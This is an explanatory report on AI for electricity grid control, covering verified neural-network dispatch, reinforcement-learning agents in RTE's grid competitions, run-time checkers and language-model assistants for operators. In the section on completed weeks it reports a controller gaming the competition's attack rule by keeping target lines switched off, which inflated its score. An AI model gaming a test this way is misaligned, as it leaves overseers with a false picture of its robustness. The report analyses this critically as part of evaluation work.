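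An outage would cost other people far more than the charging company. For example, suppose the fast design causes load shedding that disconnects 1,500 MW for two hours, and customers lose 10,000 euros for every megawatt-hour they do not receive, or 30 million euros in total. If the company uses the fast design for four hours every night, it earns an additional 7.7 million euros a year. With these illustrative figures, the losses exceed the extra income if such an outage happens more often than about once every four years. If the company doesn't have to pay for the outage, the fast design is profitable for it however often outages happen.

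The company may not have to pay if its AI fails. Stewart and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable when an AI-enabled device disturbs the grid. Customers can also pay more even without an outage. If the largest sudden change in charging exceeds the output of the largest power station, the grid operator may have to buy more reserve and pass on the cost to everyone. Drivers whose data leak lose privacy, and the company may never compensate them.

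COGNITO counts some of this harm, but mostly from a utility's point of view. The highest score for economic cost represents the organisation's own bankruptcy. Reliability statistics normally belong to the local network company, so an aggregator might give itself a zero for them. If it also ignored lost supply, outage duration and safety outside its own business, the fast design's total would fall from 28 to 15, and the same platform would count as low risk.

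Not using AI also has consequences, which Stewart and colleagues rate separately. They rate them high for detecting faults but only moderate for autonomous grid control, the use with the most dangerous failures. Without any control, the charging company would lose the 17,500 euros it saves from each hour of shifted charging. The slow design keeps that saving, so the fast design's additional 5,250 euros an hour should be weighed against its additional harm.

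A company cannot calculate the combined effect of all aggregators from its own records. Van Soest and colleagues recommend that energy companies tell regulators which AI applications they intend to use, and that regulators set up places to test those applications before deployment. A regulator with this information could add up the largest load changes that the companies can cause and test what happens when all their systems receive the same false price.

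## A neural network that computes dispatch, with proven limits on its errors

Engineers can calculate in advance the worst error of a single neural network that computes dispatch. Developers train the network on thousands of solved optimal power flow problems to predict the cheapest dispatch directly from the demand. A conventional solver has to keep lines and generators within their limits. The network only imitates solutions that met those limits, so its dispatch may overload a line or require more power from a generator than it can produce.

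### Where the extra speed is useful

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) compares the speed of its neural networks with that of a conventional solver on 240,000 dispatch problems, enough to simulate one day in 10,000 variations. On a test grid with 9,241 nodes, the solver took 711 seconds on an idealised set of 24 processors, while the neural networks took 0.64 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). An operator could use this speed to test tomorrow's schedule against thousands of possible demand patterns.

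A single dispatch run gains much less. The conventional solver needs about 0.07 seconds of processor time per problem, which hardly matters if the operator calculates dispatch every five minutes. Even the full equations for alternating current (AC), which are much harder than the linear ones in this test, no longer take long to solve. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) cites a solution for 78,484 nodes in about 16 seconds on a GPU. Real market software also prepares for equipment failures and decides which power stations to start, which takes longer. Still, speed is a better argument for using a neural network in large simulations than for letting it set the next five minutes of dispatch.

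### The problem in linear form

The linear version of optimal power flow looks for the generator outputs p that minimise

total cost = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

under three conditions:

total generation = total demand

−F ≤ S(p − d) ≤ F

lowest output ≤ p ≤ highest output

Here c contains the generators' offers, d the demand at each node, and F the line limits. The matrix S converts the surplus or deficit at each node into flows on the lines. If its entry for a node and a line is 0.4, an extra 10 MW supplied at that node adds 4 MW to the flow on that line. Engineers call this the DC version because it ignores losses and assumes constant voltage levels, although it describes an AC grid.

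A network that imitates this calculation takes d as its input and predicts p for every generator except one. The remaining generator, called the balancing generator, supplies the rest of the power, so total generation always equals total demand. Its output therefore includes the combined errors of all the other predictions.

### Turning the network into constraints

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) proved properties of neural networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) then applied the idea to neural networks that compute dispatch.

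Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number y, and passes on z = max(0, y). This "max" is the only part of the network that is not linear. To remove it, Venzke and colleagues gave each unit a binary variable b, which can only be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

z ≥ y

z ≥ 0

z ≤ U × b

z ≤ y − L × (1 − b)

L and U are lower and upper bounds on y. If b is 0, the second and third constraints force z to be 0, and the first then requires y to be zero or negative. If b is 1, the first and fourth force z to equal y, and the second then requires y to be zero or positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

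Suppose a network has one such unit and sets a generator's output to

output = 50 + max(0, 1.2 × (demand − 100)) MW

The generator's limit is 100 MW, and demand runs from 100 to 150 MW. Tests at 110, 120, 130 and 140 MW give outputs of 62, 74, 86 and 98 MW, so the network passes them all. In the encoded version, y runs from 0 to 60, so L = 0 and U = 60. The solver finds the demand that maximizes 50 + z − 100. When b = 0, the output is 50 MW, which is within the limit. When b = 1, z equals y and reaches 60 at a demand of 150 MW, where the output is 110 MW. The worst violation over the whole demand range is therefore 10 MW.

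A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of binary values, far too many to try. The solver first lets some of the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an easy linear problem whose answer is at least as bad as the true worst case. If that answer is smaller than a violation the solver has already found, the solver can discard all the combinations covered by that linear problem.

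### What ordinary tests missed in 2020

Venzke and colleagues tested this on seven grids with 9 to 300 nodes. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each grid they solved 100,000 random cases, trained five networks with 150 units each, and compared the largest violation found in those cases with the proven worst case. The table gives averages over the five networks, in megawatts.

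| Nodes | Maximum demand | Generator limit: worst in samples | Generator limit: proven worst | Line limit: worst in samples | Line limit: proven worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
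| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The average prediction error was below 1 per cent on every grid, yet on the 118-node grid the network could exceed a generator's limit by almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. Ordinary testing would have been enough to reject that network, because it found a 149 MW violation. The proof was more useful for the line limits, where testing found overloads of at most 15.6 MW but 511 MW was possible. On the 57-node grid, the search proved that no demand in the range could overload any line.

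In about half of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the balancing generator. All the worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, but a tester cannot test every combination of extremes, because 99 loads, each at its lowest or highest value, have about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations.

On a laptop, finding good values for L and U took an average of 3.4 minutes, and the final search took an average of 1.4 minutes. Comparing the network's dispatch with the true optimum was much slower. The solver took 25.6 minutes for 118 nodes and did not finish within three hours for 162 or 300 nodes.

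Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut that weakens the claim of an exact proof. They fixed a unit's binary variable if the unit was always on or always off in the 100,000 samples, which was true of more than half of the units. But a unit that was off in every sample might switch on for other inputs in the range. The search would then skip those inputs and could miss a worse violation. Fixing a unit is safe only if L and U prove that it never switches.

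A developer can reduce the worst violations by training the network on a wider range than it will face in use. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of use from 60–100 per cent to 68–92 per cent, the worst violations on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. But the narrower range covers fewer of the days when an operator would want to use the network.

### Full AC equations and training on the worst case

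The full AC equations multiply voltages by currents, so the encoding with linear constraints is no longer enough. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses a verification program called α,β-CROWN, which encloses each non-linear step between straight lines. If y runs from −60 to 60, for example, the upper line for max(0, y) is 0.5y + 30. At y = 0 the line gives 30, but the unit's true output is 0, and such gaps add up from layer to layer. The program removes this gap by splitting the range at zero and treating each half separately. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of such parts at once on a GPU.

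If the program runs out of time before it has split the range finely enough, its upper limit on the violation is still valid but may be far too high. An exact search that finishes finds the worst violation and the demand that causes it.

Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds of network on grids with 57 to 793 nodes. The first predicts the generators' power and voltage settings, and a conventional program then calculates the flows. This method was 40 to 140 times as fast as a full optimisation, but the verifier cannot handle the program's repeated calculations, so it cannot prove anything about the lines. The second network predicts the voltage at every node, and simple formulas then give all the flows. This method was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a full optimisation, and the verifier can check every limit. However, its predictions do not balance power exactly, and on the 793-node grid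 the active power at individual loads matched the actual demand only to about 85 to 90 per cent on average.

Earlier training methods penalised violations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that this cut the proven worst generator violation by at least 25 per cent. Giraud and colleagues also penalised the verifier's upper limit on violations across the whole demand range. The table shows how far the voltage network could exceed a generator's active power limit, in per-unit values, where 1 normally stands for 100 MW.

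| Nodes | Worst in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst in 5,000 tests, worst-case training | Proven upper limit, ordinary training | Proven upper limit, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The proven limit fell from 3,820 to 4.66, but the violations in the tests hardly changed. Giraud and colleagues explain that the enormous limits after ordinary training come largely from loose enclosing lines and short computing times (100 or 300 seconds). Much of the improvement may therefore come from the network becoming easier to verify. The lower limit is still useful to an operator, because a limit of 3,820 is too high to be informative. The true worst case for the 793-node network lies between 0.76 and 4.66.

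The method also removed every possible line violation on the 57-node grid and reduced the proven limits on the other grids by a factor of at least seven. On the largest grid, voltage could still leave its permitted range by up to 35 per cent of its normal level. Operators usually keep voltage within a few per cent of normal, so this is not yet a usable guarantee. The method increased the training time for the largest grid's network from 20 hours to 28.

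### Repairing an answer before anyone uses it

If a network asks a generator for too much power, software can simply cut the request to the limit. In the one-unit example this turns 110 MW into 100, but then 10 MW are missing. A repair layer is an extra calculation after the network that fixes such problems. Klamkin and colleagues use one that first keeps every prediction within the generator's limits. If the total is too low, it raises all generators by the same share of their unused capacity:

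share = (demand − predicted total) ÷ (total capacity − predicted total)

Suppose demand is 150 MW, the first generator is at its limit of 100 MW, and the second is at 40 MW with a limit of 60 MW. The share is the 10 MW shortfall divided by the second generator's 20 MW of unused capacity, or one half, so the second generator rises by 10 MW to 50 MW. Supply then equals demand, and both generators are within their limits. But if the line connecting the second generator to the grid can carry only 45 MW, the repair overloads the line by 5 MW.

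Klamkin and colleagues allow overloaded lines but add a large penalty to the cost when they occur. A second network estimates a cost that no dispatch can go below. If the proposed dispatch costs 5,050 euros and this lower limit is 5,000, the dispatch is at most 1 per cent more expensive than the best one. When the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, a conventional solver takes over. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the combination was 925 times as fast as the conventional solver alone on the 9,241-node grid. At 0.5 per cent, it was 64 times as fast, because more cases needed the solver.

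Since the certificate covers only the total cost, a small overload can pass if its penalty fits within the tolerance. An operator should therefore also compare S(p − d) with the line limits. This check takes one multiplication per answer and catches the overload even without any proof about the network.

Klamkin and colleagues argue that checking each answer is better than verifying the whole network in advance, because a rare worst case could rule out a network that is almost always good. Their argument is convincing for simulations and wherever a conventional solver has time to step in. But with a proof made in advance, the operator knows before installation how bad an unchecked answer could be. The proof also covers inputs that an attacker might choose because they are rare.

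Other repairs do enforce the line limits. Software can look for the permitted dispatch closest to the network's answer, but Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, point out that this can be about as much work as optimal power flow itself. A cheaper repair in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) starts from a dispatch that is known to be safe:

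repaired dispatch = safe dispatch + κ × (network's dispatch − safe dispatch)

The software searches for a large κ between 0 and 1 that keeps the result within all limits, halving the search interval at each step. In a linear model, if the safe dispatch puts 30 MW on a line with a 50 MW limit and the neural network's dispatch puts 55 MW on it, κ can be at most 0.8.

For the full AC equations, a repair has to check voltage and current limits as well as the balance of power. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) places a correction layer that runs a power flow calculation between the neural network and the grid. Even if that calculation finds a balanced state, some voltages or currents may still be outside their limits.

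### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to one set of weights. If the vendor retrains the network on last month's data, the operator needs a new proof and should also check that the file in the control room contains the weights that proof covers.

The proof also covers only the chosen range of demand. In the one-unit example, a demand of 160 MW gives an output of 122 MW, but the search did not cover that case. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100 per cent of their maximum because the problem often had no solution there without disconnecting customers. An operator facing loads that high would not have the guarantee. Software can compare each input with the proven range before using the network's answer, but this check will not catch false measurements that stay inside the range. The network would then compute a dispatch for conditions that differ from those on the actual grid.

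A change in the grid's layout invalidates the proof for the lines. Suppose two identical lines share 80 MW equally and each can carry 50 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry all 80 MW, even though demand and the network's answer haven't changed. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout. Their 118-node grid has 186 lines, so repeating the final search for the failure of each line would take about four hours, at an average of 1.4 minutes per search. Repeating it for all 17,205 pairs of failures would take about 17 days. The searches would probably find many violations, because the network was not trained to respond to failures.

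Chehade and Zhu avoid this by making the layout part of the input. Their network repeats the steps of a conventional solver, and training changes only the step sizes. Once further steps no longer change the answer, that answer is the optimum of the linear problem, even for layouts absent from training. The guarantee does not hold if the software stops earlier to save time.

A perfect answer to the linear problem still does not fit the real grid exactly. Johnson and Shin calculated how much an operator would have to change such answers to satisfy the full AC equations. On average, the smallest correction involved generators with 15.6 per cent of total capacity and raised the cost by 1.10 per cent. They did not test neural networks, but a network that imitates the linear solution perfectly would need the same corrections. Using the full equations removes this error but does not correct errors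 in the line data. In the 14-node test by Xu and colleagues, those errors did more damage than false weather data.

These proofs also treat each dispatch separately. A network could dispatch a generator at 40 MW now and 100 MW five minutes later. Both values would be within the generator's output limits, even if its output can change by only 20 MW in that time. Giraud and colleagues leave such ramping limits to future work. Until a proof includes them, the operator has to compare every new dispatch with what the generators are producing at that moment.

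## Reinforcement learning agents tested on a simulated transmission grid

A proven limit on a neural network's errors covers one dispatch at a time. Running a grid for a week at five-minute intervals takes about 2,000 decisions, and each one changes the options for the next. Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make such sequences of decisions. The agent observes the state of the grid, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts how the agent chooses actions to maximize the total reward over the whole sequence.

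An agent learns from its mistakes, so nobody can train it on a real grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that training therefore required a simulator, and that the simulator is the open-source program Grid2Op. In 2019, RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, started a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which teams submit agents that operate a simulated grid.

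### A week on the simulated grid

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the 2020 rounds. At each step, the agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every node, and a list of disconnected lines. It can switch equipment, change the output of power stations (which engineers call redispatch), or do nothing.

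A substation normally joins its lines, generators and customers at one electrical point, but it can also divide them between two. This switching sends power along other routes, which can relieve an overloaded line, and it costs almost nothing. Redispatch costs more because the operator has to compensate the owners of the power stations. The agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions.

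The agent is not allowed to act on the same equipment too often. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. The episode ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

The score for a week runs from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. Doing nothing earns 0 and finishing the week earns 80. The last 20 points are for lower operating costs, and no agent earned any of them in 2020.

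### An opponent that disconnects lines

The robustness track of 2020 added an opponent, a simple program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The final test used 24 weeks that the teams had not seen. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of Huawei with 46.89. The organisers' baseline, an expert system that follows hand-written rules, scored about 25. Nine of the 24 weeks remained unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand is higher.

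Learning explains only part of these scores. Huawei's team first built a search over 200 actions selected with expert rules, and this search scored 40 to 45. A neural network that imitated it scored about 40, and reinforcement learning raised that to nearly 50. On a second track, which varied the share of renewable power instead of attacking lines, an agent without learning came second with 49.32 points, behind the winner's 51.06.

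The ten best teams on each track all simulated an action before taking it. Marot and colleagues add that the teams used simple rules, such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit.

Training against an opponent may also have helped the agents. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared leading agents from the robustness track with one from an earlier round that had no opponent. The robustness agents did better under both sets of rules, and the older agent's score dropped sharply once lines began to fail. But different teams built these agents, so training against an opponent may not be the only reason for the difference.

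### From the early rounds to 2026

According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the test grid grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020. By 2023 it had 186 lines in three zones, and an agent could act in each zone separately.

In 2022 the winning agent used tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing the first step. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested this method on the small grid from 2019, in episodes of 8,064 steps, or four weeks. On average, an agent that did nothing survived 10.5 per cent of the steps, the best agent without tree search 91.8 per cent, and the agent with tree search 98.43 per cent. The tree search result required a very simple reward that counted only survival. Because it is a share of steps rather than of completed episodes, about 3 per cent of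 episodes would still end in a blackout if failed episodes ended halfway on average.

The 2023 round required agents to raise an alert when they might not be able to handle a line failure in the next hour. The French software company Artelys topped the leaderboard, and its *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports an alert score of 61.13 for its agent, compared with 48.97 for the next contender. The agent combined a neural network for switching with an optimiser for redispatch, and simulated every action before taking it.

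The latest round of the competition is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that ranked among the top five in the validation phase. It completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test without a learned decision rule. Learned components in earlier versions brought no measurable improvement, and an agent that chose actions directly became worse with training. Other models might do better, but a controller can evidently perform well in this competition with a good list of actions and a simulator.

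### Checking each decision before it takes effect

These agents use a simple form of run-time assurance, which means checking a controller's decisions while it operates and replacing it when a check fails. A grid operator could build it as follows:

1. While every line carries less than, say, 90 per cent of its limit, the system leaves the grid alone or reverses earlier changes.
2. When a line exceeds that level, the learned controller proposes several actions.
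3. The checker rejects actions that break a fixed rule, such as a request for a power station to change output faster than it can.
4. It simulates each remaining action, and also doing nothing, for the next few steps.
5. If at least one action keeps every line within its limit, the system carries out the best one. Otherwise the fallback takes over, as it does when the checker misses its deadline.
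6. Afterwards, the system compares the measured flows with the prediction. A large difference suspends the learned controller until staff have found the cause.

Suppose a line is at 96 per cent of its limit, and the simulation shows it reaching 104 per cent in ten minutes if nobody acts. The controller's first proposal brings this line down to 85 per cent but pushes another to 112 per cent, so the checker rejects it. The second leaves every line below 94 per cent, so the system carries it out. If the controller had made only the first proposal, the fallback, such as a conventional redispatch calculation, would have had to solve the problem.

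This check tests only the proposed action, so it does not require anyone to understand the neural network and also works with other sources of proposals. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used OptimCVXPY, a published optimiser from RTE, and tested several versions of their controller on the same 764 simulated weeks.

| Controller | Weeks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete controller | 706 |
| Complete controller without RTE's optimiser | 631 |
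| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| RTE's optimiser alone | 70 |

On its own, the optimiser did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it specified changes in output that the generators could not deliver. Inside the complete controller, which simulated the optimiser's actions before using them, it added 75 completed weeks. The simulation check probably explains much of this difference, but the complete controller also had many other ways to act, which may have contributed.

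The table also shows why a fallback is harder to find for a transmission grid than for a factory. The factory in the price-forecast tests could return to constant production for a day at little cost, but leaving the simulated grid alone led to a failure in four weeks out of five.

### When the checker fails

A checker with a wrong model of the grid can approve a harmful action. In the 2026 competition, the controller calculated how each generator affects each line, and it should have updated these numbers after every switching action. It did so in the team's own tests, but on the competition's server it read them from a copy of the grid that the server never updated, so they always described the original layout. The controller used the numbers mainly to find promising actions and then ran a full simulation of the current grid, which limited the damage. If the simulation had used the same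 outdated layout, it could have missed the error.

Artelys found that its agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74 when the organisers replaced the training simulator with a more realistic one. Retraining on the new simulator raised the score to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss.

The 2026 controller's simulations did not include unannounced line failures, so an action could pass the check and still cause an overload minutes later when a line disconnected. The checker can simulate each proposal again with one line missing, but doing so for every line on the competition grid takes 186 more simulations per proposal. The checker also needs some protected meters of its own, because otherwise any false measurements that reach the controller would reach the checker too.

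A safety check may also leave out other controllers. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, point out that research on these competitions has mostly used a single agent, although grid control is often decentralised. Two controllers in neighbouring regions might each check a plan to move 20 MW onto the same line, which has room for only 30 MW. Each plan is safe if the other controller does nothing, but together they overload the line by 10 MW.

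The 2026 controller was fast enough for the competition grid. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and its slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five-minute step. A national grid is much larger. LF Energy (2026), a foundation for open-source energy software, announced a different competition that uses a model of the French grid with 7,000 nodes, about 60 times as many as the 118 here. Some events also leave no time for any check. Under the 2026 rules, for example, a line that exceeds twice its limit disconnects immediately.

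Finally, the checker may find no safe action. Many of these situations result from earlier decisions that looked harmless. In the 2026 tests, some weeks ended because the generators could no longer adjust enough to balance supply and demand. At the end of these weeks, the generators could reduce their total output by a median of only 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW at the end of completed weeks. The controller's normal check looks only ten minutes ahead, so it easily misses this gradual loss of flexibility. During an overload, a second check looks 40 minutes ahead. Without it, the controller completed 688 weeks instead of 706.

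Looking much further ahead is difficult. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which actions would leave the grid still running 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the classifiers ranked them correctly only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A real operator can disconnect some customers, known as load shedding, which can save the rest of the grid. The competition excludes this option by ending the simulated episode when customers are disconnected. A plan for run-time assurance should therefore state when load shedding begins and who may order it. Otherwise, a checker that rejects every proposal would leave the overload in place.

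### From simulation to limited control

An operator can introduce an AI controller in stages, each of which reveals problems that did not show up in the previous one. The operator first tests the software in simulation, then connects it to real equipment in a laboratory. In the next stage, called shadow operation, the AI receives live data and staff record its recommendations but do not carry them out. The AI controls a small part of the system only after these stages.

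AI4REALNET is still mostly in its early stages. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its official report on the European Union's research portal CORDIS, describes a test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Some programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures so researchers can measure how well an agent recovers. Other tests examine operators' workload and their trust in the AI.

AINETUS is the project's assistant for grid operators. In a presentation also titled *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa (2026), lists reinforcement learning agents, a fast power flow solver, alarms that predict when an agent will fail, and a screen on which operators can accept suggestions. The team planned to combine these parts in April 2026 on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) at RTE. This step would test whether the parts work together, not whether they can run the French grid. Enlit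 World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the assistant is now available to anyone and that one of its two intended uses is the move from simulation to real operation. The software should alert the operator when missing data prevent it from acting alone.

RTE's own work on assistants is also research. The announcement of Marot's talk *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* lists them among the company's internal development projects. Another assistant grew out of an entry in the 2023 competition. *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, a blog post by Dang, one of its developers, describes software that suggests three switching actions and simulates them. The operator accepts, changes or rejects each one. The team planned to train the software on data from 2021 to 2023 and test it on the second half of 2024. Such a test takes less effort than shadow operation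 and helps prepare for it.

Records from shadow operation can test an AI's single decisions but not a whole sequence of them. Suppose the AI recommends splitting a substation at 10:00 and the operator redispatches a power station instead. From 10:05 on, the AI receives data from a grid that its own decision would not have produced. The records are better for testing the checker, because staff can have it predict the result of every action that operators actually take and compare the predictions with the measured flows. If the checker is often wrong about the operators' actions, staff should not trust it to check the AI's actions.

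Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has tested an AI on real equipment. The AI coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices to keep the voltage steady in a local network, a smaller task than switching transmission lines. Sandia's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes three stages of testing. After computer simulations, the team connected the AI to commercial inverters in a laboratory, where a real-time simulator imitated the rest of the grid. The laboratory tests showed how the AI performed with late messages and slow data links, which the earlier simulations had not captured well. The team then used it to control equipment at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, one of which includes a data centre.

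The team ran the system for one full day with the AI and one without it. The voltage, normally about 5 per cent too high, moved closer to its target. This is useful evidence that the controller works on real equipment, but weather and demand differ between days, and two days are too few to observe a rare failure. Sandia describes no shadow stage between the laboratory and live control.

Sandia also leads a testing project called STAISYS, short for Scaled Testing for AI Systems according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors. The project will place AI products in software copies of energy systems and attack them there. According to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, the team also plans to use statistics to estimate how much harm each kind of attack does and how uncertain that estimate is. As of August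 2026, these were still goals, with no published results. Such tests would fill a gap in the RTE competitions, where the opponent disconnects lines but does not break into the agent's computer or alter its data.

When giving an AI limited control, the operator should choose a part of the system small enough to fail safely. The company with 200,000 chargers could give a new AI control of 1,000 of them. Even if all 1,000 started at once, demand would rise by only 7 MW.

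### How much a completed week proves

The 2026 controller failed in 19 of 208 final weeks, or 9 per cent. Given the sample size, the long-run failure rate could reasonably be between 6 and 14 per cent. The grid is artificial and the opponent attempts an attack in each of three regions about every 32 hours, so these figures are not a prediction for France.

An agent may also complete a week because it faced few attacks. The competition's opponent never attacked a region where one of its possible target lines was already disconnected. The 2026 controller exploited this rule by keeping one such line in each region switched off whenever it could, without first simulating the effect. Over the 764 test weeks, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62, so more than 90 per cent of the weeks had none. The tactic raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706, but a real attacker could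 choose another line and would find the grid already weakened. Testers should therefore count the attacks an agent withstood as well as the weeks it completed.

An agent that never fails in testing can still have a considerable failure rate. If it fails in a share p of all weeks, the chance that it survives n independent weeks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When this chance falls below 5 per cent, n weeks without a failure are good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. The table gives the smallest such n.

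| Failure rate to rule out | Weeks without failure | The same in years |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 weeks | 299 | 6 |
| One in 10 years | 1,557 | 30 |
| One in 100 years | 15,577 | 300 |

A single failure during testing raises the second requirement to almost 2,500 weeks. Simulation can supply that many weeks, but shadow operation cannot. In validation, the 2026 controller needed about 84 seconds of computing per simulated week, so computing its decisions for 15,577 weeks would take 15 days on one machine. The result would hold only for conditions that the simulator reproduces correctly, so the main purpose of live data is to test the simulator.

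A reinforcement learning agent should be judged only on weeks that weren't used to develop it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues evaluated 14 versions of their controller on the same 208 validation weeks and chose the features that did well on them, so they needed a separate final test. In 2020, one team's score fell by ten points between validation and the final test for this reason. An operator that retrains its agent has to test it again on new weeks.

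Random weeks are also an inefficient way to test rare events. If a certain line fails once in 20 years, 208 random weeks have an 82 per cent chance of not including that failure. A tester can instead force the failure into 299 different weeks. If the agent prevents a blackout in all of them, it probably fails in less than 1 per cent of such cases. With one line failure every 20 years, that would mean less than one blackout from this cause in 2,000 years. This last estimate is valid only for accidents, because an attacker can disconnect the line at any time, including the worst hour of the winter.

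## Language models in the control room

Before anyone switches a line, grid operators read a lot of text, including maintenance requests, operating procedures and alarm messages. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next words in a text, can search and summarise this material much faster than a person. Unlike the agents in RTE's competitions, it usually has no direct control over equipment. Its mistakes reach the grid through people who rely on its summaries or through other software it starts.

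### The California outage assistant

CAISO, the California grid operator, is using a language model to help review maintenance. When the owner of a power line or power station wants to take it out of service, staff have to check that the grid can operate without it. Engineers call this removal from service an outage, even if no customer loses power. CAISO also runs RC West, which oversees grid reliability in much of the western United States. According to OATI, RC West receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per new request.

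OATI built an assistant called Genie for this work. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that Genie scans the requests, including any free-text notes, interprets them using CAISO's own dictionary of technical terms, and compares them with past outages. It then produces a nightly report of possible errors. Staff can also ask it questions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, give the example of asking which maintenance requests could limit Path 66 the next day. Path 66 is the main link between California and Oregon.

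Genie's answers include references to particular requests and procedures. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the operator's records for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes invented answers less likely, but a reference doesn't show that the answer is correct. Someone still has to open the document to check whether the answer left out an important condition.

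People still approve the requests. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, write that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will still make the final decision.

The project's current stage is less clear. OATI describes Genie as "live in a production environment", but CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* still calls the work a pilot program. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), a presentation from May, says RC West is testing a new AI tool that monitors the next day's generating capacity. The presentation does not name the tool, but OATI lists a similar capacity display among Genie's functions. Genie may have gone into full use since then, or OATI may count a late stage of testing as production. Until CAISO confirms full use, "advanced pilot" is the safer description.

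The published results don't show whether Genie improves the reviews either. OATI reports that Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. In 2025, CAISO's first planned measure of success was how much time its staff spend on reviews. In its account, OATI doesn't say how that time changed or how many errors Genie missed.

### Simulating a suggestion first

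A different design puts a grid simulation between the language model and the operator. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. A language model alone has only its training data, so a coordinating program in eGridGPT fetches current grid data and starts the control room's existing tools.

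Suppose an operator asks whether the grid would remain stable after a fault. The coordinating program writes a short script to collect the necessary files and run the stability software. If the result shows that one failure would cause others, the program writes more code to test a different generator schedule or a switching action. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses live measurements, then tests the suggested remedy. The operator should see options that have passed this test and decide which to use.

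Simulating a suggestion is a much stronger check than citing a document, because the simulation can show that a well-written suggestion would overload a line. This resembles the run-time checking of reinforcement learning agents. But if the language model also writes the code that sets up the simulation, the same error can affect both the suggestion and its test. For example, if it mixes up two substations, it may propose switching the wrong one, then simulate that same action and find no problem. Separate software should therefore set up the final simulation directly from the list of switches and generators that the operator would change.

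Choi and colleagues describe eGridGPT's design but give no success rates. Their laboratory has the means to measure them, since its simulator includes a model of the western North American grid with 8,387 substations and years of historical data. Researchers could give eGridGPT past situations and count how often it found a workable remedy, how often the simulation rejected a bad one, and how often a bad one passed.

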